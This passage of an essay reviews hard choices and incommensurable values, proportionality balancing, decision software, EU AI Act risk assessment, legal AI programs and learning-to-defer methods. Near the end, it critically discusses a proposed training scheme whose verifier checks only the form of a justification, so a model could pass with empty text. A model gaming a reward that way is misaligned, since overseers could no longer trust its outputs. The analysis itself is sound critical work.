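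Broome calls two of his own arguments for this view inconclusive, and critics have found counterexamples to a principle he used in an earlier argument. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) builds a model in which comparisons can be vague and some options are also incommensurable. He counts two options as on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one. This makes parity less mysterious, since councillors often think a colleague who votes the other way is being reasonable.

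Finally, one plan may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, even though nobody can tell which. Ignorance explains some hard cases, such as when nobody knows how many falls the cameras would prevent. But Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that a choice can remain hard once the facts are known. Jean-Paul Sartre's student had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and an exact forecast of both outcomes would not obviously have helped him. Defenders of the ignorance view can reply that he lacked knowledge of value, not of facts. Most philosophers who work on the subject reject this reply, but the example alone doesn't refute it.

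The disagreement has practical consequences, because each explanation suggests a different next step.

| Explanation | Cameras or patrols? | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparable (Raz) | No ranking exists | Choose either, since good reasons support both |
| On a par (Chang) | Comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Have the people concerned commit to one |
| Vague (Broome) | No definite answer | Make "better" more precise, then decide |
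| Unknown | An ordinary answer exists, but nobody can tell what it is | Look for more evidence, or decide under uncertainty |

### Do courts compare what cannot be measured?

Scalia's objection has counterparts outside the United States. The Greek constitutional scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis, in *Proportionality*, called the proportionality test a misguided quest for precision and objectivity in human rights cases. He later concluded, in *Total Freedom*, that "we are better off without it". He worries that courts hide moral questions behind talk of weight. If the city could lower every stallholder's rent by selling the market's recordings to advertisers, a court could weigh the savings against the loss of privacy. A critic of balancing would ask instead whether the city was entitled to sell the recordings at all. Law and Other Things' *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review* agrees that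 some kinds of balancing are objectionable, but denies that the proportionality test requires them.

In "Proportionality and Incommensurability" (2014), Endicott accepts that the interests in human rights cases often have no common measure. He doesn't think this makes it irrational for a court to decide, since people may need a decision even when reason doesn't require a particular one. The danger is that judges will present their choice as the result of a measurement.

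Defenders of balancing reply that courts compare particular options rather than privacy and safety in the abstract. Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a Brazilian constitutional scholar, argues in "Comparing the Incommensurable" (2011) that courts make these comparisons under a covering value, and that people can often see that a small intrusion is worth a large gain. Alexy needs only to assign each side one of his three grades, and he takes the constitution as the common point of view for comparing them.

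These replies work well for lopsided cases such as the tobacco warnings but help less with the market, where both sides might get the same grade. One advantage of Alexy's coarse grades is that cutting the storage period from 30 days to 29 would not turn a moderate interference into a light one, so the cameras and the patrols would remain tied, as the third premise of the small-improvement argument requires. The drawback is that the 29-day and 30-day cameras also tie, although the 29-day ones are plainly better. The necessity stage of the proportionality test solves this problem by ruling out the 30-day cameras if the 29-day ones prevent just as many falls. Software that skipped to the balancing stage would not rule them out.

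Chapman (2013), in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility*, suggests another way to compare options without a common unit: asking how fully each one satisfies each value. The patrols might achieve half of the possible safety and all of the possible privacy, while the cameras achieve all of the safety and a fifth of the privacy. Even with these percentages, somebody still has to decide whether a tenth of the possible privacy matters as much as a tenth of the possible safety. Chapman acknowledges a difficulty about the public significance of such proportions.

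### What happens when software uses one score

Much decision-making software gives each option a single score. Engineers choose several objectives, attach a weight to each and add up the results. Given any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so this software can't represent parity or incomparability. It has to treat the cameras and the patrols either as tied or as ranked. Ranking them is wrong because neither plan is better, and so is calling them tied, because a small improvement to one plan would then be enough to make it better.

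The ranking may depend on a weight that nobody has seriously defended. Suppose the city's software rates each plan out of ten for safety and for privacy, and gives the two ratings weights that add up to 1.

| Plan | Safety | Privacy | Score if safety has weight 0.5 | Score if safety has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras, 30 days | 8 | 3 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Cameras, 29 days | 8 | 3.1 | 5.55 | 6.04 |
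| Cameras, faces blurred | 8 | 6 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Patrols | 4 | 8 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

The patrols score higher than the 30-day cameras at a weight of 0.5 and lower at 0.6. The scores are equal only at a weight of 5/9, so the software will nearly always report a winner.

When ties do occur, the rule for breaking them becomes policy. If 200 cities use software that picks the cheaper plan whenever the scores are equal, all 200 will settle those ties between privacy and safety by price, although no council voted to do so. Councils deciding separately would probably have made different choices. Picking at random would restore some variety, but citizens could fairly ask why the city decided by chance whether to film them.

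Wang proposes giving the AI several sets of weights, each a permissible way to trade off the objectives. If every set favours the same option, the AI prefers it. If the sets disagree, the AI labels the choice as hard. Suppose any weight from 0.5 to 0.6 is permissible. The AI would then label the choice between the patrols and the 30-day cameras as hard, and the choice would still be hard with the 29-day cameras. It would prefer the cameras with blurred faces to the patrols, because those cameras score higher at both 0.5 and 0.6, and therefore at every weight between.

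This is much better than a single score, but it doesn't remove the need for judgment. If the designers had set the range at 0.5 to 0.55, the patrols would have won at every weight. The designers still make an arbitrary choice, but now they choose the ends of the range instead of a single weight. Wang also hasn't built the system, which would be slower and more expensive than ordinary scoring. And we can't tell from disagreement among the weights why a choice is hard. Engineers already use ranges of weights when they think one correct weight exists but don't know what it is, whereas Wang assumes there isn't one. The arithmetic may look the same, but more research would narrow the range only in the first case.

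A partial order avoids weights. The software ranks one option above another only if the first is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one, and it leaves all other pairs unranked. This places the 29-day cameras above the 30-day ones but leaves the patrols unranked. It also fails to rank some easy cases. Wang points out that this method can't rank preventing the Holocaust above eating a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect.

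Designers can also use thresholds. Chang discusses values that trump others, as when no amount of chocolate could make up for losing the use of one's limbs, and values that trump others only past a certain point. The city could program its software never to recommend cameras in changing rooms, whatever the gain in safety, and to use a range of weights for everything else. This approach suits rights with a core that the law protects absolutely. Near a threshold, however, a tiny difference can change the outcome completely.

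Software that may choose any unranked option also needs to remember its past choices. Suppose it replaces the 29-day cameras with patrols, and a year later replaces the patrols with 30-day cameras. Neither replacement was worse than what it replaced, yet the city now has a worse system than it started with. Under Broome's remedy for people, someone who chooses the patrols over the 29-day cameras must also choose them over any inferior cameras, unless they repudiate the earlier decision. Software could follow the same rule by recording the options it has turned down.

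### Chang on machines and hard choices

Chang has applied her theory to AI. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she said that law, ethics and economics all rest on the mistaken assumption that one of two values must be better or the two must be equal. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang regards using weights to settle every tradeoff as one of two fundamental mistakes in AI design. The other is using measurable proxies for values, as when a hiring program looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff.

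In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that machines recognise hard choices and ask a person. She argues that the relation between two options always permits flipping a coin if they are incomparable, or if it is uncertain or indeterminate which is better, but never if they are on a par. People choosing between options that are on a par can commit to one, and she thinks the commitment gives them a new reason to choose it. A machine might predict what someone would commit to, but it can't make the commitment for them.

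This is persuasive for marriage and careers, which are Chang's usual examples. It fits public decisions less easily. A council can commit the city to patrols by voting for them, but there is no comparable act when a robot has two seconds to choose between two spills. The ban on coin flips also seems too strict. Wang thinks it's fine to pick arbitrarily between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, neither of which is better. Wang also complains that Chang doesn't say which kinds of AI she has in mind, or why they should recognise hard choices when nobody demanded this of older software. Wang's answer to the second question is that AI agents do more general work with less supervision, so failing to recognise hard choices matters more.

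Language models can easily write that a choice is hard, but Wang doubts that this means they recognise hard choices, since they may only be predicting what people would say. Training them on human preference data does little to help, because the data don't show why a person picked one option over another. The person may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and then come to prefer it.

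### Fundamental rights under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes the dispute practical. The Act bans AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk, imposes safeguards on high-risk systems and leaves minimal-risk ones largely alone. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, which sounds like the expected loss in the Hand formula. But the Act also counts harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and human dignity.

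Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022) doubted that anybody could do this properly. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, they discussed the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act and argued that rights often have no common measure and are hard to compare, and that respecting human dignity partly means not valuing people in numbers. A single AI system usually threatens several rights at once, so combining the threats into one figure requires somebody to decide how much each right counts. The right way to combine them also depends on the setting. Doctors usually worry more about missing an illness than about a false alarm, while criminal courts worry more about convicting the innocent.

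They also object that a figure looks objective even when it rests on political choices, can lead people to think that violating rights is acceptable up to some percentage, and draws attention away from risks that nobody has measured. These are good reasons to distrust a single overall score, but they count less against separate, rough grades for each right. Regulators can also ignore risks that they have described only in words.

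Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, take the opposite view. They argue that regulating AI systems differently requires sorting them by risk, and that the Act already relies on quantification to do this. The Commission said in 2021 that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money. Gasiola and colleagues reply that courts sometimes award money for such harms. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred abroad. Where money is a poor measure of harm to a right, they recommend ordered grades of severity, like Alexy's.

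They also argue that the Act puts severity first. If regulators multiplied probability by severity, a grave but very unlikely harm could score lower than a trivial but common one. A harm with a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in 10,000 would score 0.1, while one with a severity of 1 and a probability of one half would score 0.5. Yet the Act bans police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in each case. Under a severity-first approach, regulators first identify systems that could do serious harm and only then consider probability, which may move a system to a lower category.

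The main attraction of severity-first sorting is that, as a kind of threshold, it needs only an order of severity and not a common unit. But Gasiola and colleagues combine it with a balancing analysis that also considers the benefits of the system and the costs of regulating it, which raises the problem of comparison again. The ban on facial recognition is also weaker evidence for quantification than they suggest, because it shows that legislators ranked some uses of AI as worse than others, not that they measured the difference.

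Gasiola and colleagues hope to infer the weight courts give each right from which one wins in each case. In support, they say that much of economics assumes measurable values behind people's rankings. But in Wang's account of economics, the numbers in a standard utility function need only preserve the order of someone's preferences. Wang's point about Lisbon also applies to courts. A judgment in favour of data protection over the freedom to run a business may mean that the court ranked data protection higher, or that the court had to decide between two options on a par. Treating every judgment as a ranking would build into the data the assumption that Chang rejects.

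Probability is hardly simpler. A small risk in each conversation adds up over many conversations. If an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of harming someone in each conversation and has five million conversations a year, it should cause about five harms a year, and the chance of at least one is over 99%. A company could also test its system on 100 people, observe no harm and report a probability of zero, even though a system that harms 2% of users would pass that test about 13% of the time.

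Companies have an incentive to choose whichever method gives the lowest risk figure, a practice Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". The Act leaves room for this because a provider whose system falls within a listed high-risk area can avoid the high-risk classification by concluding that the system poses no significant risk, and the Commission has not prescribed a way to calculate that risk. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, calls the design of methods for assessing risks to rights the Act's "elephant in the room".

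The two sides are close on this point. Orwat and colleagues observe that legislatures and the highest courts normally decide how far one right may give way to another, and they object to leaving such decisions to companies and technical bodies. Gasiola and colleagues want companies to report probabilities under several interpretations instead of one. Regulators could require the same for severity and for the weight of each right, as in Wang's proposal. If a system counted as high-risk under some permissible weights but not others, the company would have to disclose that, and the regulator could decide which category applied.

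## How have researchers built open standards into software?

Researchers in AI and law wrote programs for open standards decades before the EU regulated AI. Bench-Capon and Visser, in *Open Texture and Ontologies in Legal Information Systems*, note that people usually classify these programs as rule-based, case-based or statistical. For a shop with oil on its floor, what a program does when the law doesn't settle the answer matters more than which type it is. Some programs leave the question to a person, while others try to answer it by extending past decisions or expert verdicts.

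### Separating easy questions from hard ones

*The Design of a Legal Analysis Program* (Gardner, 1983) described a program that would answer some legal questions and recognise others as open. Anne Gardner counted a question as open if competent lawyers could argue it either way. She developed the program in her Stanford dissertation, *Artificial intelligence approach to legal reasoning*, which she published as a book in 1987. The program dealt with how people form contracts, which Evens (1989), in a review of the book, thought a convenient subject because it requires little legal background.

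Suppose a supplier texts a shop, "Could you use 40 cases of oil at $30?", and the shop replies, "Yes, send them." If the first message was an offer, there is now a contract. If it was only an enquiry, the shop has made an offer that the supplier can still refuse. Gardner's program had rules for terms such as "offer", some commonsense knowledge and typical examples. It consulted the examples when the rules gave no answer or conflicting answers, and to check the answers the rules did give. It settled easy questions itself, but for hard ones it set out the possible arguments and what would follow from each answer.

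The program could detect a disagreement only if its rules and examples contained one. If nobody had entered an example in which a message like the supplier's was only an enquiry, the program could treat a hard question as easy. Gardner's dissertation presents its methods for telling hard questions from easy ones as a first attempt.

Programmers could also mark the open terms in a law before writing code. In *The challenge of open-texture in law* (2024), Guitton and colleagues tested whether people agree on which terms are open. They had 26 participants mark legal texts and compared the results in pairs. The average agreement was 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Four people were enough to flag the clauses that contain open terms, since adding twenty more gave similar results.

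A small team can therefore find the clauses that will be hard to encode. But even "a reasonable time" is sometimes easy to apply, as when oil is left at the entrance all afternoon. A cleaning robot therefore needs a test like Gardner's, which depends on the facts as well as the wording.

### Setting out both sides

In the 1980s, Marek Sergot and other computer scientists rewrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program. This worked fairly well because the Act relies on precise concepts like age and place of birth. In a 1988 paper, Sergot and Trevor Bench-Capon proposed a way to represent vaguer laws. In *Open Texture and Argumentation*, Bench-Capon illustrates the problem with vague terms using an imaginary benefit for pensioners whose home is "hard to heat". With a program that follows this rule, the pensioner has to decide whether the home is hard to heat, even though that is the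 only difficult question and the pensioner came for help.

In their 1988 paper, Bench-Capon and Sergot rejected two ways of programming a vague term such as "hard to heat". A programmer could replace the term with something precise, such as the size of the heating bill, but a court might not accept that interpretation. The program could also give the term a probability or a degree of truth, but Bench-Capon and Sergot thought that nobody could choose such numbers sensibly, so their precision would be spurious. They proposed storing the reasons for and against applying the term. The program would derive "yes" from some reasons and "no" from others, and present the results as competing arguments. The user would pick the better argument, at least until someone found a way to program what makes an argument persuasive.

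In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) encoded the junction rules of the UK's Highway Code for self-driving cars. One rule requires drivers to stop at the line and wait for "a safe gap in the traffic". The Code also uses phrases such as "take extra care", and the researchers accept that a car may need additional rules to interpret them. Whoever writes those rules decides how much risk to other people is acceptable to save the passengers some time, even though the software looks like a translation of the Highway Code.

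HYPO, a program by Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley, took its arguments from past trade secret cases. It described each case by dimensions, such as how many outsiders the owner had told about the secret. One end of a dimension favours the owner and the other favours the person accused of taking the secret. CATO, which Ashley and Vincent Aleven designed to teach law students, used simpler factors. A factor is either present or absent, and it always favours the same side.

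Both programs build arguments in three steps. If they covered spills, a shop might first cite a case in which the court excused a delay because the only clerk was giving first aid. The injured customer could reply that the shop in that case had put out a warning cone, or could cite a similar case that a shop lost. The shop could then answer that the cone was too far away to make a difference. The programs stop there, and the user has to predict which argument a judge would accept.

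Somebody also has to decide which factors each case contains. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026), a study of whether language models represent CATO's factors internally, shows that this can require care. One factor is whether people could have obtained the information by taking the product apart and studying it, while another is whether the defendant actually did so. A program that confuses the two will cite the wrong precedents.

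### What past decisions settle

HYPO and CATO produce arguments from precedents but do not work out which new cases the precedents settle. The philosopher John Horty built on a proposal by Grant Lamond to develop a theory of how precedents settle new cases, called the reason model. Under this model, a court that decides a case ranks the reason it relied on above all the opposing reasons in that case, and later courts must not contradict that ranking.

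Suppose a customer slipped on oil in a busy aisle (p1) that had no warning cone (p2), while the only clerk was helping someone who had fainted (d1). The p factors favour the plaintiff (the customer), and the d factors favour the defendant (the shop). The court found for the shop because of d1, so it ranked d1 above p1 and p2 together. This means d1 also outranks p1 alone, because removing one of the customer's reasons can't improve the customer's case.

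| Factors in the new case | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| d1, p1 | Shop must win | d1 already outranks p1 |
| d1, d2, p1, p2 | Shop must win | d2 only makes the shop's case stronger |
| d1, p1, p2, p3 | Open | No court has ranked d1 against a set of reasons that includes p3 |

Let p3 be the fact that somebody had warned the clerk about the oil before the other customer fainted. The next court may decide this case either way, but if it finds for the customer, it has to rely at least partly on p3, because d1 already outranks p1 and p2. Its decision then adds to the ranking. If it holds that p3 alone outranks d1, a later court must find for the customer in a case with only p3 and d1.

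In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty shows that the reason model is equivalent to a seemingly different account of precedent that is closer to how lawyers usually talk. In that account, a later court can narrow an earlier court's rule as long as the narrower rule still supports the earlier result. For example, the later court could say that first aid excuses a delay unless the staff already knew about the spill. Horty concludes that courts gradually build a shared ranking of reasons more than they create rules.

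Other models don't use the reasons that courts give. Under the result model, which *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains, a precedent settles a new case only if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. Suppose the first shop had also laid a non-slip mat (d2), but the court relied only on the first aid. A second shop with d1 and p1 but no mat must still win under Horty's model, while under the result model its case is open, because the missing mat makes it weaker than the first shop's.

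Horty's model settles more cases, but it needs the reasons for each court's decision as input. American juries usually give no reasons, and their verdicts don't bind later juries. The model therefore has far fewer usable precedents in negligence law, where juries usually decide what was reasonable, than in areas where judges write opinions.

Precedents can also contradict one another, but Horty's basic model assumes that they are consistent. Canavotto's *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* studies a version in which a court only has to avoid adding new contradictions. It proves that the court then always has at least one permitted decision and never has a duty to decide for both sides. A computer can also check this quickly. With ten factors on each side, there are about a million pairs of opposing reasons, but if there are 50 past decisions for each side, Canavotto's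 method needs at most 150 comparisons.

A more serious difficulty is that which cases the precedents settle depends partly on how designers describe the facts. Designers could connect "one clerk on duty" and "clerk giving first aid" directly to the verdict, or group them under an intermediate factor such as "staff could not have come sooner". In *The Role of Intermediate Factors in Explaining Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon discusses a finding by Canavotto and Horty that adding intermediate factors settles some open cases and opens some settled ones. Bench-Capon would use intermediate factors to explain decisions but not to constrain them. If another designer did let them constrain decisions, two programs with the same precedents could give different results on whether those precedents already settle a case in a shop's favor.

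Factors also don't capture differences of degree. Delays of four minutes and forty minutes could both count as "slow clean-up", although a court might excuse only the shorter one. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) describe how researchers came to think that factors were not enough and added dimensions to models like Horty's. They also warn that courts may not respect these constraints in practice. When a program reports a case as settled, the result therefore shows what a consistent court would do, and the court that hears the shop's case may decide differently.

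### Learning a ranking from experts

Horty's model leaves a case open if earlier decisions don't settle it. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson wanted a program that could decide such cases by generalising from experts' verdicts. They called their field machine ethics. Their best-known early program, MedEthEx, dealt with whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

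MedEthEx used three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. People scored how strongly each of two possible actions would satisfy or violate each duty, from +2 to −2. Ethicists said which action was right, and the program searched for a rule that fitted their judgments.

The Andersons trained the program on only four cases. It learned that the worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would cause any harm or give up a large benefit. The scoring scheme allowed 18 cases of this kind, and the rule agreed with the ethicists on the other 14.

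MedEthEx could learn from so few cases partly because people had already done most of the judging when they assigned the scores. It could not read a patient's history and decide whether fear had made a refusal less than fully autonomous. It also couldn't add a fourth duty, or handle a different kind of dilemma without new verdicts to learn from. It relied on experts who agreed. A cleaning robot trained this way would need agreed verdicts about spills, but Jaeger's mock jurors were often divided over whether a defendant had been negligent. The designer would have to choose whose verdicts to use, and the resulting rule would give an answer even where people disagree.

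### Arguing about which value comes first

Other researchers made the ranking itself open to argument. They used defeasible logic, in which a conclusion stands until a stronger argument defeats it. Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher in AI and law, first applied such methods to conflicts between statutes. Lawyers prefer the more specific law, the more recent law and the law from the higher authority. A program can easily apply each principle, but they may conflict. For example, a city's new by-law on wet market floors may be more specific and more recent than a national safety law, but the national law has more authority. Prakken at first always preferred the more specific law, but later accepted that people can argue about which principle should take priority.

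Bench-Capon used a similar idea for conflicts between values. In his system, each argument promotes a value, and one argument defeats another unless the audience prefers the other argument's value. He illustrates this with *Pierson v. Post*, an American case in which Pierson killed a fox that Post was hunting with hounds. The majority held that a hunter owns a wild animal only after seizing it, because a looser test would make the law unclear. A dissenting judge thought Post should win because fox hunting was useful and the law should encourage it. The result depends on whether clarity or social usefulness ranks higher. In a later version of the system, the decision becomes an argument for ranking clarity higher in similar cases.

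A fixed ranking does not always fit what courts do. In cases about warrantless car searches, the US Supreme Court has sometimes seemed to prefer law enforcement to privacy and sometimes the reverse. A program could account for this if it represented how much each value stood to gain or lose. Bench-Capon and Prakken proposed a threshold that a decision has to meet for each value. Giovanni Sartor, an Italian legal theorist (not the Sartor who encoded the Highway Code), proposed a trade-off in which a greater loss to one value requires a greater gain to the other. In the fox case, a judge would ask whether encouraging hunters was worth the amount of uncertainty it would cause.

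Sartor's proposal is closer to the balancing stage of the proportionality test. But Bench-Capon examined a series of the car search cases and found no evidence that the judges needed anything more sophisticated than thresholds. That is only one line of cases, and judges may weigh more finely than they describe in their opinions. Alison Chorley and Bench-Capon also tried giving each value a numerical weight. Their program gave good results, but Bench-Capon thinks it did little to explain why one argument is more persuasive than another.

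*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, which Sartor co-wrote, applies defeasible reasoning to the EU AI Act. A right such as privacy holds by default, but a proportionate reason can defeat it. New evidence can defeat that reason in turn, as when a city learns that its facial recognition system is biased. The paper describes three ways for a university to award scholarships with AI. The first is to ask for students' consent and store little data, which promotes privacy. The other two do without consent, at the expense of privacy. One considers only income, which promotes social assistance, and the other considers only academic performance, which promotes merit.

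A program that used this framework could identify the conflict and revise its conclusion when the facts changed, but a person would still have to decide whether merit justifies the loss of privacy. The framework allows the answer to vary between scenarios, which fits the car search cases better than a single ranking of rights would. Its designers have not yet turned it into a full formal model or software.

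### Can a program check how an argument is built?

In *Closing the Loop*, Heydari and Leowald (2026) propose training language models on law that a separate program can verify. In some AI systems for mathematics, a language model already proposes the steps of a proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects them. In the legal version, the model translates statutes and precedents into a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks the result. During training, the model gets a higher reward for translations that pass more of the checks.

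The formal language extends Catala, a programming language for laws that state a general rule and then add exceptions. Suppose a by-law gives shops three minutes to clean up a spill, but allows ten if the clerk is giving first aid and only one if the spill is at the entrance. If the clerk is giving first aid while there is oil at the entrance, both exceptions apply, and Catala reports a conflict instead of choosing between them. It also reports a gap if no rule applies. Researchers who used Catala to encode French family benefits found an error in the government's software. But a conflict between two written exceptions is easier to detect than the tradeoff implicit in the words "a reasonable time".

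Heydari and Leowald recognise that no checker can prove that a court struck the right balance. They argue that their proposal is still promising if either of two assumptions is true.

1. A meaningful part of the law leaves no room for competing interpretations.
2. Arguments about open standards have some qualities that a program can verify, such as whether they discuss every affected right.

The first assumption is hard to deny. German law specifies when a legal deadline starts to run and what happens if the last month is too short, so a program can calculate the date. This is useful because missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims, according to Heydari and Leowald. But calculating deadlines doesn't help a robot decide how long to leave the oil, so for open standards the proposal depends on the second assumption.

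Their main example is the test from *United States v. Lopez* (1995) for whether an activity affects commerce between the states enough for Congress to regulate it. The test has five factors, including whether the activity is economic and whether its link to commerce is too remote. For each factor, the language model enters "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and writes a justification. The kernel checks that the model has addressed all five factors in the right order and without certain contradictions, but it doesn't check whether the activity really is economic.

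A similar check could improve a city's argument about cameras in its covered market. It would reject the argument if the city skipped the necessity stage and never considered a shorter storage period. But if two arguments differed only in whether the city rated the loss of privacy as moderate or serious, both would pass, even if one led the city to approve the cameras and the other led it to reject them.

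Completeness is also difficult to verify. A program can check the rights covered in an argument against a list, but somebody has to decide whether non-discrimination belongs on the list alongside privacy. The program can also check that a justification is present, but not whether it is any good, so a shallow paragraph under each heading would satisfy the kernel. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* found that language models' analysis of proportionality was shallow.

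The required structure may be open to dispute. In the *Lopez* example, the kernel enforces the principle that if an activity is not economic, the other factors cannot justify the law. But in *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the Supreme Court said that it did not need to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of non-economic activity, so the kernel would reject an argument that the Court had left available. The second of the five factors is a provision tying the conduct to movement between states. If that factor supports regulation, the kernel treats the analysis as mistaken because it should have ended earlier, so the factor can never count in favour of the law. In Europe, a kernel that insisted on four separate stages of proportionality could reject the reasoning of the European Court of Justice, which often merges necessity with balancing.

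A program can check the structure of a balancing argument only after people have settled what that structure should be, and the check may reveal little about the argument's quality. This would matter during training too. Heydari and Leowald say that a model can't game the reward, since the kernel never certifies an invalid deduction. But for open standards the kernel checks only the form of a justification, so its verdict would give the model no incentive to write a good justification instead of an empty one. The proposed reward also includes a score for how faithfully the formal version reflects the original law. Calculating that score requires translating the code back into ordinary language and comparing the meanings, which is less certain than checking a proof.

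Heydari and Leowald haven't yet compared their design with other legal AI. They cite a study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. A computer could read that code, but it may still have misstated the law. In another study they cite, translating contracts into logic improved a model's answers when people guided the translation, but often made them worse without guidance.

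The researchers also expect open standards to become easier to verify as courts decide more cases, based on Horty's model. Suppose a court bans a moped from a park because it is fast and dangerous, even though people ride it for fun. The court has ranked speed and danger above fun, so a motor scooter that is just as fast and dangerous is banned too. An ambulance is still undecided because the court has not weighed its emergency purpose. A later ruling on the ambulance would settle that question too.

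This is plausible for questions that come up repeatedly, but new technology brings reasons that no court has weighed, such as a cleaning robot's ability to watch every aisle at once. A higher court can also reopen a question that seemed settled. *Stewart v. Dutra Construction* (2005), which Heydari and Leowald cite in support of their argument, concerned whether a dredge was a vessel. The appeals court treated the question as settled because it had already held that a similar construction platform was not a vessel. The Supreme Court reversed and held that the dredge was a vessel. A kernel that relied on the earlier precedent would have approved the appeals court's argument.

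## When should an AI leave the decision to someone else?

An AI may have reason to leave a decision to a person because the person would decide better, or because the person has the authority to decide. Often only one of these reasons applies. A shop clerk on a first shift can tell more reliably than a cleaning robot whether a customer lying on the floor has fainted, but has no authority to decide how many staff the shop should employ. The manager has that authority, even if the robot's records would give a better estimate of how many staff are needed to handle spills. An instruction to "ask a human" doesn't specify which reason applies, and the two reasons lead to different rules about when to ask and whom.

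### Asking someone who decides better

Computer scientists have a precise rule for when a program should defer to a person who may decide better. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces the rule's simplest form, abstention, to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. The program incurs a fixed penalty whenever it declines to answer, so it should answer only when its expected loss from a mistake is smaller than that penalty.

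Suppose the robot detects someone near the floor in aisle five, who has fainted or is reading a label on the bottom shelf. A mistake counts as 100 units of harm, and calling the clerk counts as 5. Under abstention, the robot calls the clerk whenever its chance of a mistake is above 5%.

This leaves out the clerk's mistakes. Mozannar and Sontag include them in a method called learning to defer. If the clerk is wrong 4% of the time, those mistakes add an expected loss of 4 to the 5 for asking, for a total of 9.

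| Robot's error rate | Cost if the robot decides | Cost if it asks | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 | 9 | Decide |
| 12% | 12 | 9 | Ask |

Under learning to defer, the robot should ask only when its error rate is above 9%. At 8%, it should decide alone, although it would have asked under abstention.

The robot's and the clerk's error rates both have to be for the kind of case at hand. If the clerk is watching through a dim camera at night and is wrong 20% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 25, and a robot with a 12% error rate should decide alone. The clerk may also know things the robot can't detect, such as that this customer always sits on the floor to read labels.

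Mozannar and Sontag argue that designers should train a program together with its rule for when to ask an expert. A simple program can't learn everything, so it does best to specialise in the cases that the expert gets wrong. They construct an example in which a program trained on two groups of cases does badly on both, but can learn one group well if it leaves the other to the expert.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that the standard version of the method also assumes that people's abilities never change. In practice, doctors are available only during their shifts and may become less accurate when tired, as Dang, Montreuil and colleagues note in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026).

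Asking can also delay other questions. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue to the calculation, so the cost of asking includes the extra time later questions have to wait. If that adds 6 to the cost of calling the clerk, asking costs 15, and the robot with a 12% error rate should no longer ask. The robot also can't ask when the queue is full.

Saketos and colleagues also consider how a system learns its own error rate. In their model, the system finds out whether an answer was right only if it asks an expert. A few lucky answers early on could make it overconfident, so that it stops asking and never discovers its mistakes. To prevent this, they have the system assume that it is less accurate than its record suggests until it has asked often enough. They also assume that the experts are always right, which makes the method easier to analyse but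 less suited to open standards.

### Deferring without a right answer

All these calculations depend on knowing what counts as a mistake. Dang and colleagues say that deferring to experts would be "ill-posed" without a consistent source of truth, because no one could measure how reliable the experts are. In the case of the customer on the floor, an ambulance crew can be that source because it can establish whether the customer fainted.

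In other cases a right answer exists, but nobody observes it. If a magistrate jails a defendant until trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have fled. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that existing methods of learning to defer don't directly apply when outcomes are missing, because nobody can assess how accurate either the people or the machine would have been.

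Open standards raise a harder problem because, when people disagree about whether a four-minute delay was reasonable, there may be no hidden fact that would show who was right. Suppose 100 shop managers consider the delay, and 60 of them call it reasonable. The robot always answers "reasonable", but it could instead ask a randomly chosen manager. The penalty is still 100 for a mistake and 5 for asking.

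| What counts as a mistake | Cost if the robot decides | Cost if it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreeing with most managers | 0 | 5 + 40 = 45 | Never ask |
| Disagreeing with the manager it could have asked | 40 | 5 | Always ask |

The managers' opinions are the same in both rows, but the calculation gives opposite results. Somebody has to choose between the two definitions, and accuracy data can't settle the choice. The majority decides the answer under the first definition, and whichever manager is on duty decides it under the second.

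Researchers can easily overlook such a choice once they have turned people's judgments into data. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method partly on detecting hate speech. People dispute what hate speech is, but the calculation has to treat each label as correct. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two people labelled 120 episodes of an AI agent and found it comparatively hard to agree on whether the agent had complied with a written policy. They met and decided to count an episode as compliant if the final result complied, even if the agent had corrected missteps along the way. This is a sensible reading of the policy, but a stricter supervisor could reject it. People also disagree about when an agent should ask before acting. The three annotators of *DelegationBench* (2026) were unanimous on only 79 of 156 scenarios.

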